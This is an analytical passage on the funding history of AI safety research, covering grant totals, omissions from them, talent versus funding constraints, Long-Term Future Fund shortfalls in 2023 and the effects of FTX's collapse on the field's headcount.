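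Late and missing records have misled others who compared years. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025), which covers effective altruist funding for all causes, first concluded that this funding had fallen steadily since 2022. A commenter then found that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing up to half of its 2025 grants for global catastrophic risks. A revised version added these grants and several funders missing from the original count, and withdrew the conclusion. The new totals for 2024 and 2025 were more complete, but could no longer be compared with earlier years.

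A larger database may not give a more reliable total. In 2026 Manifund combined the records of many funders, but AI software assigned most of the labels showing which cause each grant supported. Some of the totals are guesses because not every funder reports its grants.

### What the totals leave out

McAleese's series mostly covers grants from private funds, and most of what it omits would raise the total. He estimates that AI companies' safety teams would add about $32m a year, and academic research not funded by the usual private funders would add $1m.

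Government spending is probably the largest omission from McAleese's figures. His 2024 count of $111.2m includes the US National Science Foundation's programme but not the British institute. If the institute's budget that year was £66m (about $84m), including it would raise the total by three quarters. One reader had earlier forecast $189m for 2024. That forecast allowed only $20m for the British taskforce, because nobody outside it knew how many years its £100m was meant to last. Most of the difference between the forecast and McAleese's count came from the companies, the taskforce and the money the reader expected from the Future of Life Institute.

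Small donors account for less of the total. Members of Giving What We Can, who promise at least 10% of their income to charity, gave $22.7m in 2021. About a tenth went to charities concerned with the long-term future, and McAleese guessed that about $1m a year went to AI safety. Some of that money passed through the Long-Term Future Fund, so adding it to the total could count some of it twice.

The total is too high in other ways, because it includes FTX grants that recipients may never have received or may have had to return, and it covers all of AI safety, not only alignment research. For 2024, the omissions are probably larger than these errors. Adding $32m for companies, $84m for the British institute and $2m for universities and small donors would bring the 2024 total to about $229m, even before correcting the low figure for Open Philanthropy. But much of the British money paid for testing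 AI models, so this larger total is an even worse measure of spending on alignment research.

### Compared with spending on AI

Farquhar estimated that organisations spent $6.56m on AI safety in 2016. The forecasting group AI Impacts, which republished *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, used provisional data to put the value of that year's AI start-up deals at about $5bn. On these estimates, investors invested about $760 in AI start-ups for every dollar spent on AI safety.

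The ratio gives a fair idea of how small the safety field was, but the $5bn excludes government grants and research that companies such as Google paid for out of their own income. Including those would widen the gap. On the other hand, start-ups can take several years to spend the money they raise, and they use some of it for sales and offices, whereas Farquhar counted only money spent during the year.

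The ratio also does not show how much the field should have received. A start-up that sells photo-sorting software adds to the $5bn but creates little need for alignment research. A theoretical result about AI's goals also does not cost more to produce when investors put more money into chatbots.

The ratio of investment in AI start-ups to spending on AI safety was falling at the time. AI Impacts estimated that start-up investment had been growing by about 50% a year, which would put it at roughly $2.2bn in 2014. That was nearly 1,300 times what Farquhar's two organisations spent on AI safety that year. Farquhar's total almost doubled in 2015 and doubled again in 2016, but from such a low base that it rose by less than $5m over the two years.

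## Was lack of money what kept the field small?

The equivalent of about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022, more than two decades after the Singularity Institute opened, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). People in the field disagree about why there were so few. Some blame a lack of money. Open Philanthropy's staff and 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice to people interested in effective altruism, argued for years that suitable researchers were harder to find than money. Others blame funders for having too few staff to judge all the proposals and for being unwilling to support some kinds of work.

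A field is funding-constrained if more money would produce more good work, and talent-constrained if suitable people are scarcer than money. A simple test is whether a research group would gain more from another good researcher or from that person's salary, perhaps $100,000 a year. A group that could quickly hire someone just as good would gain more from the money. The answer depends on the group's hiring standard, because good people seem more plentiful when the standard is lower.

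### Before 2015

Money was clearly short before 2015. The two main groups spent $1.75m in 2014, and the Oxford institute had taken on less relevant projects to pay its bills. Todd, the co-founder of 80,000 Hours, recalled in the charity's *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* that in about 2012 the movement had plenty of interested people but hardly any money. Salaries at 80,000 Hours were then around £15,000 a year.

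When the Future of Life Institute offered grants in 2015, applicants asked for about 15 times what it awarded. Open Philanthropy added money to the round, and most of the projects that were funded only because of this went fairly well. In that round, at least, more money bought more research of reasonable quality.

The evidence that lack of money held back the Singularity Institute is weaker. Its staff told Karnofsky in 2011 that they had no immediate plans for extra money, and a year later he advised donors to withhold funding because he doubted the value of the institute's work. The field was therefore short of money partly because few donors found its plans convincing.

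### Scarce researchers and scarcer mentors

By 2015 some donors were willing to increase their giving. *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), by the charity 80,000 Hours, advised effective altruists to focus more on working directly on important problems and less on earning money to donate, and gave AI safety as one example. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had more money for AI safety than it could spend well.

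The research company Ought was in a similar position. In *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019), the fund's managers explained that they had earlier given Ought only a small grant because hiring held it back more than money did.

Todd gave a reason why money might not solve such a problem. Biomedical researchers had told 80,000 Hours that the best scientists often produce far more than their colleagues. If a laboratory pays all its scientists roughly the same, another exceptional scientist is worth much more to it than the salary.

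Surveys of effective altruist organisations suggested the same thing. In 2019 the organisations rated their shortage of talent at 3 out of 5 and their shortage of money at 1 out of 5. But *EA doesn't have a talent gap* (2018) had already argued that the balance between talent and money differed from one cause to another, and a commenter there objected that organisations calling themselves effective altruist did only a small part of the work that mattered. The surveys also covered only organisations that had already found donors, so they would have missed anyone who could not raise the money to start one.

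80,000 Hours later regretted the word "talent". It explained in *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* that a field usually lacks particular skills, so readers can learn little from a general call for talented people about whether they themselves are needed. In AI safety, the scarcest skill seems to have been the ability to supervise other researchers. The 2023 summer programme of SERI MATS, which pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors, received 460 applications and accepted about 60. The programme cost less than $1m, so neither applicants nor money can have been very hard to find, but few people could have served as mentors.

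Universities had the same difficulty. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) described Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley as the only academic laboratory with enough people working on technical AI safety to sustain itself as a group. The fund offered up to $200,000 to David Krueger's new laboratory at Cambridge, partly so that doctoral students who cared about safety would not have to join groups working on something else.

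The shortage of experienced people has continued. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a recent review of hiring needs, found plenty of young technical researchers but too few senior ones to guide them. In *80,000 Hours says we need more people* (2026), a job seeker asked why strong candidates still could not find jobs. The manager of 80,000 Hours' job board replied that many roles needed very specific skills, and that organisations might not have enough managers to take on more staff.

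This evidence does not fully separate a lack of talent from a lack of money. Mentors need years of training, which somebody has to fund. Senior researchers were probably scarce in 2021 partly because funders had paid for so few junior posts a decade earlier.

### What the acceptance rates measure

The Long-Term Future Fund accepted 19% of applications in one round of 2021 and 54% in another. The fund calculated the two percentages differently, so they are not a reliable measure of how much money was available.

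*The Long-Term Future Fund has room for more funding, right now* (Asya Bergal, 2021) reported that the fund had received 129 applications in the earlier round and rejected 33 without a full evaluation. The fund eventually made 25 grants from that round, or 19% of all applications. *Long-Term Future Fund* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues) excludes quick rejections from the later round's acceptance rate. Excluding them from the earlier round too raises its rate to 26%.

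| Round | Applications | Fully evaluated | Funded | Share of all applications | Share of those evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | 91 | Not given | 13 | 14% | Not given |
| Early 2021 | 129 | 96 | 25 | 19% | 26% |
| Late 2021 | Not given | Not given | 34 | Not given | 54% |

The acceptance rate therefore doubled during 2021 instead of nearly tripling. Lack of money did not limit the fund late that year. It had asked larger funders for enough to make every grant that met its standard, and received $1.4m from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $2.6m from Open Philanthropy. Most of the applicants it evaluated and rejected presumably fell short of that standard.

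Bergal thought that many people could do something useful but needed more guidance than the community could provide. A commenter on Bergal's post argued that if the fund would not pay the wage an applicant requested, it must think the work was worth less than that wage, so the applicant should take an ordinary job and donate the earnings. If the managers would be sorry to see that happen, the commenter argued, they could still make good use of more money. Bergal answered that a rejected applicant might have a better project to propose, but finding it would take a lot of the managers' time, and they had little to spare.

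The managers also had reasons not to fund as many people as they could. In the same year, Adam Gleave, who helped run the Long-Term Future Fund, wrote that he would rather have ten researchers who each produced 1.1 units of research than eleven who each produced one. The total is the same, but a larger group spends more time communicating, and a field's reputation depends partly on the quality of its average researcher. As a rough guide, he would gladly pay $50 for an extra hour of a typical junior safety researcher's time, lean towards paying $100, and lean against paying $200.

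### The shortages of 2023

In July 2023 John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, wrote in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* that money had become the main limit on alignment grantmaking within the past month or two. For years before that, he wrote, grantmakers had told him that they had money left over after funding every project they found promising. He was relying mostly on word of mouth, but the Long-Term Future Fund's accounts support his claim.

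The Long-Term Future Fund raised its standard for grants at the end of 2022 because less money was available for projects like those it supported. Under the new standard, it would have rejected 28% of its earlier 2022 grants, based on its own scores. In the spring of 2023 it was spending about $1m a month, and on 3 July it had $992,871 in reserve.

Linch (2023), one of the fund's managers, wrote that it expected to be $4.1m short over six months. The fund believed it could spend $1m a month well and wanted another $200,000 for running costs, for a total of $6.2m. It expected $700,000 from donors other than Open Philanthropy, which had promised to add $2 for every $1 they gave. That would bring the fund's income to $2.1m.

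By 13 September, donors had given or firmly promised about $1.1m, and matching raised that to $3.3m. That left $2.7m of the $6m grant budget unfunded, or $450,000 a month over six months, which is the shortfall the fund reported that September. The reported shortfall therefore seems to be what was still missing after a fairly successful appeal. Linch thought the fund was no longer badly short of money for those six months, though it could still make good grants with more.

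Lawrence Chan, another of the fund's managers, wanted to support between a third and a half of the AI safety applications he had looked at, far more than the fund could afford. Oliver Habryka, also a manager, expected the next $1.3m to pay for some of the best grants he had seen as a grantmaker, many of them for people who had just finished SERI MATS and wanted to continue their research. He was unsure about the value of funding beyond about $2m. The fund quoted both men in its appeal, but Habryka's account is more credible because he had reservations about the fund and had not been raising money for it publicly.

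Open Philanthropy was short of staff. In September 2023 Ajeya Cotra was the only person there who worked mainly on grants for technical safety research. She had started making grants in November 2022 and spent her first few months helping applicants, mostly academics, who had lost FTX money. She was putting off an open call for proposals because she would not have had time to read them. Open Philanthropy's teams for AI governance and for training new people were also understaffed. Cotra said that Open Philanthropy wanted to spend more on AI safety, but that someone hoping to start a research organisation would not necessarily find it easy to get a grant.

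Staff time does not explain everything, however. One person pointed out in the discussion of *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* that Open Philanthropy had raised its standard for grants after FTX collapsed because there was less money overall. A funder that lacked only staff would have had little reason to do so.

### Money for organisations, little for newcomers

All three explanations can be true at once because a small grant can take nearly as much work as a large one. Suppose that any grant takes 40 hours to evaluate and one employee has 1,600 hours a year to evaluate them. That employee can make 40 grants a year, which total $40m if each is for $1m but only $1m if each is for $25,000. A funder with a lot of money and few staff will therefore prefer large grants, even if it thinks some small projects are just as promising for their size.

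In 2022 Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants averaging about $1.3m, while the Long-Term Future Fund made 135 averaging $38,000. The person who calculated these figures for the discussion of Wentworth's post concluded that an established group might get $1m from Open Philanthropy more easily than an individual could get $10,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund. Another participant thought it mattered more whether the grantmakers already knew the applicant. New organisations usually need money to start, so well-connected people are also the most likely to have one.

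An extra $1m could have paid for about 26 average grants from the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023. At Open Philanthropy, some of it might have gone unspent until someone had time to find a use for it. Open Philanthropy could have given the smaller fund more, but the two were trying to become more independent of each other. In an update from EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, Open Philanthropy said it wanted other grantmakers to guard against its blind spots. It was also reserving most of its support for the projects it thought best, and it warned donors not to take its offer to match their donations as a strong endorsement.

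People therefore formed opposite impressions of the field depending on whom they asked. *A plea for more funding shortfall transparency* describes someone who spent about six months deciding whether to do alignment research or earn money to support it. None of the people they consulted said the field was seriously short of money. In a comment on Wentworth's post, someone from the research group FAR AI said the group could use more money. It would still rather hire a sufficiently good researcher than receive that researcher's donations, they said, but the choice was much closer than it had been.

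Some people in that discussion doubted that a very large increase in funding would help. One compared alignment with cancer research, where large amounts of public money may have paid for many useless projects. Doctors can at least test a cancer drug on patients, but nobody has an equally clear test of whether an alignment idea works. Without one, the average researcher might decide what counts as success, and grants would follow that judgment. Others replied that machine learning is a huge, largely publicly funded field that still makes good progress, and that experiments on trained models give alignment researchers useful feedback too. The warning is more persuasive for abstract theory than for experimental work. It also concerned a hypothetical $100bn a year, so it has little bearing on whether the Long-Term Future Fund should have received another $3m.

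### Did losing FTX's money shrink the field?

The available headcounts show strong growth after FTX collapsed in November 2022.

| Full-time equivalents | 2022 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 | 2 times |
| Governance, policy and other work | 100 | 500 | 5 times |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 2.75 times |

The number of technical researchers also exceeded the forecast. A model based on the 2022 data predicted 484 for 2025, but the new count was 604. Growth may have slowed briefly, since the list in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* includes 14 technical groups founded in 2022, 10 in 2023 and 15 in 2024. These numbers are too small to show that FTX's collapse caused the dip, and founders who had raised money before the collapse could still have opened groups in 2023.

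The counts are rough. Their author found organisations with an AI search tool and estimated staff numbers from their websites. A researcher at the Berkeley centre pointed out that it had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed, and that many Chinese groups were missing. Another commenter thought the count for a Cambridge centre included many people working on unrelated subjects. Some of the recorded growth may come from a more thorough search in 2025.

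More seriously, the analysis counts people at organisations but almost nobody who works alone. People living on individual grants were among those most exposed to FTX's collapse, yet if a hundred of them had left the field in 2023, the totals would barely have changed.

Other things changed at the same time. OpenAI released ChatGPT the month FTX failed, and many more people became interested in AI safety. One commenter on Wentworth's post was amazed at how many skilled people were moving into interpretability from other fields. Governments also began hiring. The 2025 count includes 50 technical staff at the British institute and 50 non-technical staff at the new European AI Office, neither of which depends on charitable grants. Some private donors also had less to give because technology shares and cryptocurrency prices fell.

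Another participant in that discussion said that FTX's low standard for grants had led people to start more projects and encouraged others to join the field. When the money stopped, many of these people applied to the remaining funders, which made the shortage worse. The loss therefore probably left the field with fewer people than it would otherwise have had, especially independent researchers, but there is no sign that the field as a whole shrank.

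Charitable grants are a poor guide to the number of researchers. McAleese counted slightly less grant money in 2024 than in 2022, yet the workforce grew by hundreds over roughly the same period. Companies and governments employed some of these people, and charities could still spend multi-year grants from earlier years.

### Did donors decide which research was done?

If a few funders supply most of the money, researchers may choose topics to please them. Linch gave this worry as a reason to support the Long-Term Future Fund, which would let small projects disagree with Open Philanthropy without fearing for their future grants. This is evidence that some people had the worry, but not that Open Philanthropy ever punished a critic.

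Funders can also make a field more uniform unintentionally. The commenter who challenged Bergal thought that if fund managers reject projects that make sense only to the applicant, the people who remain will all share the managers' views. The commenter noted that academic reviewers had rejected at least 34 pieces of work that later won Nobel prizes, even though reviewers could read the finished papers, while grantmakers see only proposals. Bergal replied that the fund deliberately chose managers with different views and gave a lot of weight to strong enthusiasm from any one of them. She did not want to fund people on talent alone, because weak work could put good researchers off a young field.

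Agent foundations, a kind of mathematical theory, is the clearest example of work that struggled. It mostly failed to impress Open Philanthropy's reviewers when they assessed MIRI in 2016, and by late 2024 most research of this kind was still below Open Philanthropy's standard. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists only eight people at active groups devoted to it, about 1% of the people it counts in technical work.

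Individual theorists lived on small grants. In early 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund gave Wentworth $35,000, although four of its six managers gave his proposal the highest possible score. Bergal and colleagues reported that Adam Shimi received $60,000 for a year of independent alignment research, then found money tight and needed another $17,355.

The late-2024 forum post about work that Open Philanthropy would not or could not fully fund gave several other examples, with reasons.

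| Work | Reason given |
|---|---|
| Most agent foundations research | Below Open Philanthropy's standard |
| Political campaigns | Foundations cannot contribute to them |
| Many think tanks outside the US | They did not want to appear under American influence |
| Technical charities such as FAR AI | Open Philanthropy supported them, but probably too little, partly because it had trouble hiring staff |

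Only the standard for agent foundations clearly reflects a funder's opinion of the research. The others are matters of law, recipients' caution or staff time. The post's author had just helped choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and estimated that groups without access to Open Philanthropy's money had to be between 1.5 and 3 times as good to win a grant from the fund. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, had a large shortfall. Open Philanthropy had once supported the Center for AI Safety generously but no longer funded it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave the centre $1.1m and its political arm $1.6m, but the author thought they could use more.

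Cotra said Open Philanthropy was cautious about new research organisations because those with young or inexperienced founders often ran into complications that did not arise with academics or people changing careers. Open Philanthropy therefore set a higher standard for funding someone to start an organisation than for funding the same person to train.

*A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* argues that some good work can go unfunded even when each funder's decisions are reasonable. It points out that funders other than the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) may accept applications only at certain times, expect a long track record or avoid controversial subjects. Its author thought the LTFF needed well over $1m a year to fill the gaps until someone else did.

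Even so, donors' preferences probably explain only part of the field's move away from theory. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British institute, which employ about a fifth of the technical researchers in the 2025 count, do not rely on grants, yet they also concentrate on interpretability, evaluation and other experiments with trained models. MIRI turned away from theory in 2024, when it still had enough money for more than two years of spending.
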